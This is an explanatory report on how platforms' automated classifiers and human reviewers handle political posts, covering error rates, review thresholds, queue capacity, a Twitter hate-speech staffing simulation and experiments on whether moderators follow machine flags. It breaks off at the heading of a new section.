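# Error costs when automated systems flag political speech faster than people can review it

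## How a political post is flagged, queued and judged

Social media companies moderate content by finding posts that break their rules and deciding what to do about them. The rules cover threats, hate speech, fraud, false information about voting and much else. A company can delete a post, put a warning on it, show it to fewer people or leave it alone, and it can suspend the account that posted it. The large platforms now do most of the searching with software. A classifier, a program trained on examples people labelled, checks each new post and flags it if it may break a rule. Employees and contractors then check some of the flagged posts. Many platforms expanded this automation as an emergency measure early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2026 the digital-rights group EFF described it as a permanent norm.

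Elections strain this process because people post more and a larger share of what they post is political argument, which software and people both judge badly. After the US presidential election in November 2024, a wave of new users joined the social network Bluesky. Its safety team counted more than 42,000 user reports in 24 hours, compared with 360,000 in all of 2023, according to Xataka On's *Bluesky Faces Its First Big Challenge Following X's User Exodus* (2024). Bluesky (2026) attributed its early 2025 backlog of items awaiting a human decision to the same influx.

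### From score to appeal

In February 2025, a comment on Kenyan politics went through most stages of the process. A Facebook user had posted a picture about Rigathi Gachagua, Kenya's former deputy president, who was backing Raila Odinga to chair the African Union. Another user replied that the endorsement was meant for "tugeges", a mocking word for Gachagua's supporters, many of whom, like him, are Kikuyu. Meta, which owns Facebook, had added the word to its list of banned slurs in January 2024. The Oversight Board, which hears final appeals against Meta's content decisions and whose rulings bind the company, describes what followed in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*.

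The first stage is detection. Meta's software used one of the simplest methods, matching the comment against the slur list. A classifier usually assigns a score instead. Bluesky, for instance, sends each image to a commercial service that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual categories, and a fixed rule adds a "self-harm" label when the score for the matching category reaches 0.96. The score at which a system flags a post or acts on it is called the threshold.

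A platform can set several thresholds for the same rule. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual flow, in which software may delete a post at once when its confidence is very high and sends doubtful posts to trained reviewers, who also receive the posts that users report. Between those levels Meta may demote a post, showing it lower in people's feeds, and it can move its thresholds in a crisis. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would rely less on automation against hate speech, but it kept automatic removal on in Kenya because campaigning for the 2027 election had already begun. As a result, software deleted the comment before any person had read it, and Meta recorded a strike, or penalty, on the user's account.

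If the comment had gone to a person instead, it would have joined a queue. Platforms triage their queues with automated scores that decide what people look at first. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured the time between a post and its label across 10.6 million labels from 2025. Software labelled pornography within seconds, while the labels that people apply took a median of 8.4 days for "rude", 10.8 for "threat" and 13 for "intolerant". Those delays include the time before anyone reported the post, but each is longer than the last week of a campaign.

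Companies are now putting large language models between the classifier and the reviewer. For each post, the software must then either accept the model's judgment or send the case to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats this as the choice the whole pipeline depends on. Meta (2026) plans to give newer AI systems much of the repetitive reviewing and keep people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

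Notice and appeal come last. A Bluesky notice includes the rule, the severity of the breach, the user's violation count and the risk of a permanent ban. The Kenyan user appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal, correctly applying a list that was wrong. The user then went to the Oversight Board, whose questions led Meta to reconsider the word. Meta took "tugeges" off the list in July 2025 and restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it. Platforms often cite their overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse, as a sign of how often they err. The moderator's ruling would have counted in that rate as a removal upheld on appeal.

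### The two errors and who pays for them

A false positive is a legitimate post that the system flags. If a reviewer clears it, the platform loses a minute of paid time and the speaker may lose some reach. If the platform deletes or restricts the post, or suspends the account, the false positive becomes a wrongful removal. The speaker loses the post and may receive a strike. The audience loses the post too, though readers seldom complain about something they never saw. Timing also matters. Meta restored the Kenyan comment long after the African Union had chosen its chairperson.

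A false negative is a rule-breaking post that the system fails to flag, or that it flags and the platform leaves up. It harms the people it threatens or smears, and readers who believe a false claim about where or when to vote. False positives and false negatives both harm the platform too. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, mentions angry users, news stories and legislators scoring political points.

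Three rates describe how often these errors happen. Precision is the share of flagged or removed posts that break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. Prevalence is the share of all posts, or of all views, that break the rules. Companies also often quote accuracy, the share of classifications that were correct. Kayyali (2025) warns in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that a platform could advertise a classifier as "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures. If 0.3% of posts break the rules, a program that never flags anything is 99.7% accurate.

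A flagging system can have both high precision and low recall. Singh and two co-authors read 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They also read 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%. Twenty-seven posts are a small sample for estimating recall, but the split among them is informative. Bluesky had labelled six of the ten that belonged to its automated categories and none of the 17 that depended on human judgment.

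Raising a threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall, and where to set it depends on how harmful each error is and how many reviewers are available. Halevy and colleagues argue that the software should favour recall, because violating posts left on a network can do severe damage. They also argue that reviewers should make the final decisions, so their reasoning holds only while reviewers can keep up with the flagged posts.

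### Why political speech is hard to judge

Satirists copy the form of what they mock, so a classifier that matches form will also match satire. During the 2024 US campaign, Meta removed a doctored image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz under its rule against bullying and harassment, and told Engadget that it had done so by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) warned that over-enforcing this rule around an election may weaken people's ability to criticise candidates.

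Quotation causes a similar problem, since a journalist and a supporter may repeat the same words. Meta told the Oversight Board in a 2022 case that it removes posts about dangerous organisations when the user's intention is unclear, and that it prefers reviewers not to guess at intent, to keep decisions consistent. Two reviewers in that case had removed a post that the news reporting exception allowed. Meta could not explain why, and it did not require moderators to record their reasons.

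Slogans and catchwords are short, and their meanings change quickly. During Kenya's 2022 election, people used "tugeges" for Kikuyu voters they thought had voted without thinking. By 2025 many used it for anyone blindly loyal to a party. The Oversight Board thought the word might have qualified as a slur in 2022, but should not have when the comment under review appeared, and arguably not even when Meta listed it as one. The Arabic word "shaheed" has several meanings, and Meta told the Board that it was the most moderated word on its platforms.

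Some judgments need local knowledge that a reviewer elsewhere may lack. Meta removed two posts under its rule on dangerous organisations because they shared a press release from the Oromo Liberation Front, an Ethiopian political party, about the return of its head office in Addis Ababa. Meta's *Press Release By The Oromo Liberation Front* (2026) acknowledges the error. Kayyali notes that classifiers also do worse in languages with little training data, and cites leaked Facebook documents according to which software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Arabic is widely spoken, so speakers of Kikuyu or Oromo have little reason to expect better. Meta says that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but this doesn't show how well they work in each one.

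Even a fluent reviewer needs to see the conversation around a post. Of the posts that Bluesky labelled "rude", 96% were replies. Singh and colleagues, who read each post without its thread, agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies. They agreed about half the time on "rude" and two-thirds of the time on "intolerant", and people had originally applied both labels. Feerst warns not to "confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". If fifty people cannot agree whether a post is hate speech, there is no fixed answer against which to measure a classifier. Any count of false positives in political speech, including the one that follows, therefore depends on how someone interpreted the rule.

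### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that users of a hypothetical platform publish 10 million posts a day and that 0.3% of them, or 30,000, break the rules. A classifier with a recall of 80% flags 24,000 of these and misses 6,000. It also flags 1% of the 9.97 million legitimate posts, or 99,700. Of the 123,700 flagged posts, 24,000 break the rules, a precision of about 19%.

The low precision comes mostly from the rarity of violations. Researchers at Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a starker case from their measurement work: at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false. Nor is 0.3% an oddly low figure to assume. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook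 at 0.07–0.08% for nudity and 0.20–0.21% for graphic violence, though Meta counts views and takes one rule at a time. (The same report gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook, but that figure describes enforcement, whereas the 19% describes raw flags.)

If 200 reviewers each judge 400 flags in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, their review capacity, the number of flags they can judge properly, is 80,000 a day. Even in a quiet week, they leave a third of the flags unread. In election week, the volume doubles but the number of reviewers stays the same.

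| Per day | Ordinary week | Election week |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Correct flags | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| False positives | 99,700 | 199,400 |
| All flags | 123,700 | 247,400 |
| Flags reviewers can judge | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Flags left unreviewed | 43,700 | 167,400 |

Twice the posts leave nearly four times as many unreviewed flags. The platform has three ways to deal with them, short of hiring.

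If the platform removes the 167,400 leftover flagged posts without review, and they contain the same mix as the rest, it deletes about 32,500 rule-breaking posts and about 135,000 legitimate ones every day. Better triage raises the share of wrongful removals because more of the real violations go to reviewers, leaving mostly legitimate posts in the pile. With perfect triage, all 167,400 removals would be wrongful. A platform can reduce the damage by deleting only the highest-scoring posts, but this produces more false negatives. YouTube relied on automated removal in 2020, when it sent most of its reviewers home. Bluesky automated only some categories of report after a surge of Brazilian users in 2024 gave it its first backlog. Rodericks (2025) writes in *Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report* that this cut handling times to seconds for clear cases and caused some false positives.

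If the platform leaves flagged posts up while they wait for review, the same 32,500 rule-breaking posts stay up, beside the 12,000 that the classifier never flagged. After five such days the backlog reaches 837,000 items, more than ten days' work for the whole staff. Triage helps by leaving mostly harmless posts in the queue, but it can miss a post that matters. In March 2025 Meta's software flagged a video that passed off footage of a Serbian protest as a rally for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, whom the authorities had just sent to The Hague. According to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the video went into a queue for fact-checkers, who had too many posts to reach it. Meta temporarily ranked it lower in feeds outside the United States, but it still drew about 100,000 views. When a user reported a reshared copy, Meta closed the report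 without review. The Board agreed that the post should stay up but said it needed a label warning of the risk of deception. If a platform hides posts while they wait, the delay harms the speaker instead.

A platform could have its reviewers work fast enough to check every flag. Two hundred reviewers have 5.76 million seconds a day, or about 23 seconds for each of 247,400 flags. No flag would wait, and a person would look at every one. But in those 23 seconds the reviewer would have to read the thread, recognize any catchwords or jokes, and, to judge correctly, overrule the system about four times out of five. Reviewers who simply approved every flag would wrongly remove 199,400 posts a day. That is worse than careful review of 80,000 flags with automatic removal of the rest, because those 80,000 would lose their careful review too. Experiments would be needed to show where hurried reviewers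 fall between careful judgment and approving every flag.

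## How many reviewers would be enough: a simulation on Twitter data

A platform that cannot check every flag has to choose which ones a person sees. The counts in the worked example are not enough to make that choice, because they give a deleted joke the same weight as a threat left online. If the platform rates how much harm each error does, it can calculate which posts are worth reviewing, and from that how many reviewers it would need. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that number for hate speech on Twitter (now X) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

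### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a flagged post breaks the rules. Let c_FN be the cost of leaving up a post that does break them, and c_FP the cost of removing one that does not. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p·c_FN, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general principle that a classifier should choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

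p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the platform removes any post that is more likely than not to break the rules. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation (c_FP = 4, c_FN = 1), the threshold rises to a probability of 0.8. In the worked example, only about 19% of flagged posts broke a rule, so deleting all the unreviewed ones would make sense only if the platform considered a missed violation more than four times as bad as a wrongful removal.

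Now add a reviewer who always judges correctly and whose time costs k per post. Review pays when k is lower than the cost of the better automatic decision, that is, when the smaller of p·c_FN and (1 − p)·c_FP exceeds k. With costs of 4 and 1, the savings look like this:

| Probability p of a violation | Expected cost of leaving up | Expected cost of removing | Most a review can save |
|---|---|---|---|
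| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Human review is most useful at the removal threshold, where leaving a post up and removing it have equal expected costs, and adds almost nothing on posts the software is sure about. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rules, k the cost of reviewing it, c_FN the cost of missing a violation and c_FP the cost of a wrongful removal, people should review posts with p between k/c_FN and 1 − k/c_FP. Posts below that range stay up, and posts above it are removed automatically. When the two errors cost the same, this is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives the formulas for unequal costs.

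At k = 0.2 the band runs from 0.2 to 0.95, so people review nearly every doubtful case. At k = 0.5 it runs from 0.5 to 0.875. At k = 0.8 the band disappears because a review can save at most 0.8, so the software decides every case.

Error costs change during a campaign. A platform can reverse a wrongful removal on appeal in the spring, but an appeal filed on the eve of the vote will end after the polls close. Suppose c_FP rises from 4 to 9 in the last week. The removal threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.9 and, at k = 0.5, the top of the band moves from 0.875 to about 0.94. The bottom stays at 0.5 because it depends only on k and c_FN. But a false claim about polling places also does more harm that week. If c_FP and c_FN both double instead, the removal threshold stays at 0.8 and the band widens to 0.25–0.94. More posts are then worth reviewing in the week when reviewers are hardest to find. If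 k doubles too, the band stays at 0.5–0.875.

The choice of these costs is partly political. *LLM Performance Predictors* estimates the cost of an undetected error from the customers a business would lose over it, and the cost of a review from the reviewer's wage. A review came to about 0.64 of the cost of an error. The paper uses the same cost for false positives and false negatives. Voters who never see a deleted post will not close their accounts over it, so this method is likely to set c_FP too low for political speech.

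### What a full queue does to the price

Wages are only part of k. The platform has already paid its reviewers for the day, but time they spend on one post can't be spent on another. Suppose a team has time for three posts, and five arrive on which a review would save 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The team reads the first three. In a busier hour ten posts arrive, two of each kind, and the team reads both of the 0.7s and one of the 0.6s. The opportunity cost of a review, measured by the best post left unread, has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. A post on which a review would save 0.5 is therefore reviewed in the quiet hour but not in the busy one. If wrongly deleting a post costs 4 and wrongly leaving one up costs 1, that post could have p = 0.5, in which case the software leaves it up, or p = 0.875, in which case the software deletes it.

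Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at Meta, calculate such a "capacity price" for a whole review system in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, using a linear program that treats posts and reviewers' time as steady flows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) lets the price depend on the length of the queue. In its setup, a language model answers each query or passes it to a human expert, and the price of passing it on includes the extra waiting this will cause later. If the experts clear one item per round with probability μ, and each waiting item adds a penalty of c_hold per round, then the total penalty for emptying a queue of b items is c_hold·b(b + 1)/2μ. The hundredth item in the queue adds ten times as much to that total as the tenth. The best policy passes a query on only when the model's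 chance of being right falls below a threshold that depends on the backlog. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical questions, not on moderation. Taking the queue into account helped only when the experts could not always keep up.

Delays grow much faster than the workload once reviewers are nearly fully occupied. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues before making them. In one test, moving a queue to a team in Texas raised the team's work by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, against 1,660 available hours. The average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343, because the spare time had shrunk from 59 hours to 7. The paper mentions elections among the surges that Facebook uses the simulator to prepare for.

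Platforms typically keep their thresholds for sending posts to reviewers fixed, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Fixed thresholds send reviewers too little in quiet periods, when they could have corrected more of the software's mistakes, and too much in busy ones. Lykouris and Weng propose admitting a post to the queue only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the delay it would cause other posts. They estimate that delay by counting similar posts already waiting. They also point out that reviewers may do more good on types of post that are harmless on average but occasionally very harmful than on borderline posts that all do about the same small harm. In their model, if software alone or people alone make the decisions, the average loss grows at least in proportion to how long a post keeps attracting views. Under their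 rule, it grows with the square root of that time.

Full queues also block the information needed to correct the software. A platform learns whether the software was right about a post only when somebody checks. If the software makes high-confidence errors about a new campaign slogan, and reviewers are too busy to check high-confidence decisions, the errors can last the whole campaign. Saketos and colleagues assume the worst about any category that people have not checked enough. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for a post chosen mainly for the information its review would provide. Both remedies use review slots when they are scarcest, and both papers assume that the human reviewer is always right.

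### Which post comes first

Platforms once had people review reports roughly in the order they came in. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the change to the ranked queues that Meta uses now. Meta says that before the change, reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of which were trivial or did not involve a violation. Facebook's simulator scores a queue by its "review value", the bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version depends on predicted views, severity and review time, so a short post with a large audience can come before a long video with a small one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), on checking language models' answers, similarly argues that priority should depend on how likely an error is, whether a reviewer can still do anything about it, how much it matters and the resources the check takes.

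Gocmen and colleagues list three ways that platforms order posts for review. The first puts the posts most likely to break a rule at the front. The second ranks posts by that probability multiplied by the views each post gained in the last period, and the third ranks them by that probability multiplied by the views each post is still expected to gain. The first two don't account for the future. The third can fill the queue with posts that are unlikely to break any rule but might become enormously popular.

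Gocmen and colleagues use a small example to show what goes wrong when posts are ranked for review by current or expected harm. Each period one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers have time for one item. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, 10 in all. A video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, while the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video therefore ranks ahead of a new text post on both current harm (3 against 2) and expected total harm (15 against 10), and the text posts pile up. The reviewers would do better to read the text post and wait one period to see whether the video takes off, since a video that doesn't needs no review. Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a ranking formula that caps the predicted views. In simulations with the real view counts of YouTube videos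 and invented violation probabilities, the formula prevented as many violating views as existing methods with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

All of these orderings measure success by how many views of rule-breaking posts a review prevents. A legitimate post that software has already deleted gains no views, so these orderings give it no priority. Meta runs a separate system to look for its own wrongful removals. In a case about an Urdu-language news report on a terrorist organisation, the Oversight Board found that the post had entered that system after the user's appeal but had never reached a reviewer. Meta had not ranked it as a priority, and fewer than 50 Urdu speakers were working on the queue.

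A platform can move political posts up the review list. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a formula that multiplies a post's predicted views by a weight if a classifier labels it as being about civic matters, health or COVID. Raising the weight got more of those posts reviewed and fewer of the others. A weight of about four achieved at least half of the possible gain, with a modest loss for other posts. They used simulated data and hid the scales of their graphs, so the shape of the trade-off is more informative than its size.

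### One day of tweets, five months later

To learn how many reviewers a real platform would need, Tonneau and colleagues first estimated how much hate speech there was. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, each collected about ten minutes after it appeared. They drew 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), 540,000 in all. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy. A hateful tweet attacked people for traits such as race, religion or gender, while an offensive one was abusive without doing so. The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

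On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Together, that comes to roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day. Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets again in February 2023, five months after they were posted, and found that about 20% of the hateful ones were no longer online.

Twitter itself probably removed fewer than that. The data separate account suspensions from other disappearances, but they do not distinguish tweets that Twitter deleted from tweets that users deleted. Suspensions account for 8.6% of the hateful tweets, so Twitter removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of them. Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, and the margin of error includes zero. In the same kind of comparison, the difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Tweets that called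 for violence disappeared no more often than other hateful tweets, and those with the most early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, in the middle of these five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of what they found to the old moderation team, which stayed for about the first month, when most removals would have happened. Their results did not change when they excluded accounts that Musk reinstated. An earlier estimate of the removal rate for English tweets from 2020 was even lower, 3.6% after a month, so low enforcement at least predates the sale.

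### Software as the only judge

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software could have done the job without reviewers, using popular open-source classifiers, the commercial Perspective API, which scores text for abuse, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released after the tweets were collected. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech only by flagging many tweets that were not hateful. For the other tools they report average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The best of these scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish.

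Of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were offensive without being hateful. Others quoted or discussed hateful language. Politicians are not a protected group, so an ordinary foul-mouthed tweet about a candidate is offensive rather than hateful, but a classifier may still rank it close to hate speech.

The same tools were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which were hateful. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average prevalence of 0.29%, about one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful. Deleting the whole group would be justified only if missing a hateful tweet were at least about 21 times as bad as wrongly removing a tweet. If reviewers read the group instead and judged it correctly, the 21 other tweets for each hateful one would take only reading time.

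### The simulated queue

The simulation sends reviewers the selected tweets in order of hate score multiplied by the logarithm of early engagement, which is the number of likes, replies and shares in a tweet's first ten minutes. Each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people read each tweet, so one reviewer's day covers the equivalent of about 267 tweets. Tonneau and colleagues took staffing numbers from X's 2023 disclosures, which EU law requires, and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech. The simulation measures exposure as the total early engagement with hateful tweets, and calculates the share that belongs to tweets reviewers reach.

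At the reported staffing, reviewers would have prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across the six languages with published numbers. English, French and German would have had meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have had almost none. Arabic would need at least ten times as many reviewers as German for a similar result, because it has more tweets and the software ranks them worse. Reviewers would have reached about 25% of hateful tweets in German and about 1% in Spanish.

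Preventing exposure takes far less money than finding every hateful tweet. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement at all in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% received 80% of it. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion, or about $400 million a year. Getting 80% of hateful tweets in front of reviewers would cost 16.6%. The first target depends heavily on how carefully people read:

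| People reading each tweet | Tweets per person per hour | Reviewer positions, eight languages | Cost, eight languages (% of revenue) | Cost, English (% of revenue) | Cost, German ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

The careful version needs 21,665 positions to review hate speech on Twitter, more than the roughly 15,000 reviewers that Facebook reported for all its rules in 2023, a figure given by Lykouris and Weng. Very few of these positions would be in the best-served languages. At the wages the simulation assumes, the English budget pays for about 1,100 positions and the German budget for about 470. Arabic and Turkish, where detection is hardest, account for much of the rest.

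Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines that regulators can impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows up to 10% of worldwide turnover, against 1.3% of revenue for moderating every English tweet in the world. Germany's law at the time allowed €50 million, against about $21 million for German. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, and that technology does not stand in the way. For English and German the evidence is good. For all eight languages together it is weaker, since 7.9% is above the EU's ceiling of 6% and its margin below the British ceiling is not statistically significant. (No single regulator covers all eight languages, as they point out.)

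A maximum fine is also a poor guide to what a platform expects to pay. German tweets were subject to a removal law in 2022, yet hateful tweets in German disappeared no more often than hateful tweets in languages without such a law. Fines for leaving illegal posts online raise only c_FN, one of the two costs in the decision rule. If a regulator raises c_FN from 1 to 4 while c_FP stays at 4, the removal threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The platform could respond by hiring reviewers or by deleting more posts.

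### How far the numbers carry over to an election

The simulation covers hate speech, which a classifier can often rank by its vocabulary. A false claim about a polling date contains no suspicious words, and these results don't show that software would rank it near the top. The simulation also leaves out images and video. The tweets were not from an election day, and the results depend on volume. If the number of tweets doubles and staffing stays the same, reviewers read half the share they read before.

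The simulation uses early engagement, a rough proxy for exposure, both to rank tweets and to count the exposure prevented. A real queue would have to be ranked by predictions of which tweets will spread later, and these would sometimes be wrong. The simulation also assumes that reviewers reach each tweet soon after it appears, which makes the result look better than it would be in practice. Other assumptions make it look worse. The simulation has three people read each post, while many platforms have one, and X published its staffing figures after large job cuts, so Twitter may have had more reviewers in September 2022.

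The simulation's biggest assumption for political speech is that reviewers make no mistakes. It assumes they remove every hateful tweet they read and no legitimate ones, so it does not estimate wrongful removals. The top slice has about 21 legitimate tweets for every hateful one, so a reviewer who wrongly removed 5% of the legitimate tweets would remove about as many legitimate tweets as hateful ones. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers make such mistakes, especially when software has already flagged the post.

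### What newer models may change

GPT-5.1 is no longer the strongest model available, and the prompt gave it only the text of one tweet, without the surrounding conversation. It also asked for a 0 or a 1 rather than a score that could be used to rank tweets. A newer model that could read the thread might separate quotation from endorsement more often. But hateful tweets are so rare that automatic deletion would require a very low rate of wrongful flags. Suppose a model catches 80% of hateful tweets, and a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation. Deleting everything the model flags is then better than leaving it all up only if more than 80% of its flags are right. At a prevalence of 0.29%, that means wrongly flagging fewer than about one legitimate tweet in 1,700. Tonneau and colleagues do not expect models to reach certainty, because people only moderately agree on where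 hate speech begins.

Better models could help sooner by directing reviewers to the posts that need them. The decision rule requires a reliable p, but language models are not good at stating their own confidence. *LLM Performance Predictors* trains a second, simpler model to predict when the first one is wrong, using the probabilities behind its answers and its self-reported certainty. In tests with Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models, this gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than any single measure of uncertainty. Asking the models to reason step by step made them overconfident. The method also sends posts that lack context to senior reviewers, and posts that the rules do not clearly cover to the people who write the rules. The second route could help in a campaign, when new catchwords appear faster than anyone updates the lists.

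A model might also replace two of the three people who read each tweet, which would reduce the number of positions from 21,665 to 7,222. It would be an adequate substitute only if it made different mistakes from the software that ranked the tweets, because otherwise it would repeat the software's errors instead of catching them.

Languages with less training data are likely to benefit last. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested hate speech detection built on Claude and on Llama-based models in English, French and Greek. Precision was lowest in Greek for both versions, because the models labelled too many texts as hateful. During an election in a smaller language, reviewers may therefore face a longer queue of false positives, in a language few of them read.

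## What people do when a machine has already flagged the post

The reviewers in the staffing simulation had perfect judgment. Real reviewers open a post knowing that software or another user has already flagged it, and in a surge they have seconds to decide whether the flag is right. Reviewers who approve flags with little or no judgment of their own are rubber-stamping.

Whether reviewers judge flags independently can be tested by measuring two kinds of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection. Let U be the share of false flags that a reviewer approves, and O the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects. A perfect reviewer has U = 0 and O = 0. Someone who approves everything has U = 1 and O = 0, and someone who approves nine flags in ten at random has U = 0.9 and O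 = 0.1. The quantity 1 − U − O measures how much independent judgment a review adds. It is 1 for the perfect reviewer and 0 for the other two, whose decisions don't depend on whether the flag is right.

### Snapchat moderators and planted errors

The experiment closest to a platform's review queue used 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) asked each of them to judge 2,400 English text posts. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third with the general rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words highlighted and labelled. The researchers planted errors in each set. One post in ten broke no rule, so any reason shown was false, and another one in ten broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation.

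Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the legitimate posts alone, so the false reasons did not measurably mislead them. Highlighted words made them 1.34 seconds faster per post, against an average of 18.14 seconds. Most moderators (80%) looked at the general rule only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it.

This is good evidence against rubber-stamping by experienced staff, but the queue was unusual. Because 90% of the posts broke a rule, a moderator who marked every post as a violation without reading it would have scored 90%. When the moderators saw only the posts, their individual accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Crowdworkers supplied the answer key, so some of the moderators' "errors" may be disagreements about the policy. A queue in which 19% of flags are correct, like the one in the worked example, would be much harder for them to review. The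 experiment compared posts with and without explanations, but did not compare reported posts with unreported ones.

On the posts without explanations, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds a post and the slowest 45.03. The overall average of about 18 seconds matches the faster of the two reading speeds in the staffing simulation, 200 posts an hour, and is shorter than the 23 seconds per flag that reviewers in the worked example would have if they checked every flag in election week. Moderators can therefore work at that speed, at least when they review text without its thread. Calabrese and colleagues noted that data on moderators' performance were not public, so outsiders have little to compare these times with.

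### A wrong suggestion about the law

People with less training follow wrong suggestions more readily. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, recruited 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network. Each saw twelve posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. A third worked without help, a third saw one provision already highlighted with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. For everyone who had help, the software was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

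With a single highlighted suggestion, 86.7% of people chose correctly when the software was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. With arguments on both sides, the figures were 82.0% and 74.0%. Arguments on both sides therefore raised accuracy by 28 points when the software was wrong, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments. They lowered accuracy by 4.7 points when the software was right, a difference that could be chance.

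People coped worst when the software's suggestion was plausible but wrong, such as the provision on incitement for a post that was really hate speech. They coped fairly well when it suggested an irrelevant law. False flags on satire are also plausible errors, because satire resembles what it mocks.

When the software was right, people took a median of 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 with the single suggestion. The extra 32 seconds are more than the total time per flag in the worked example's election week. Choosing better categories did not lead people to choose milder penalties either. Where the software had suggested too broad a law, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of the others, though this difference could also be due to chance. The participants were ordinary users choosing among laws, so the experiment is better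 evidence of how a suggestion affects the choice of a rule than of whether a moderator would remove a legitimate post.

### The same advertisements with flags shown and hidden

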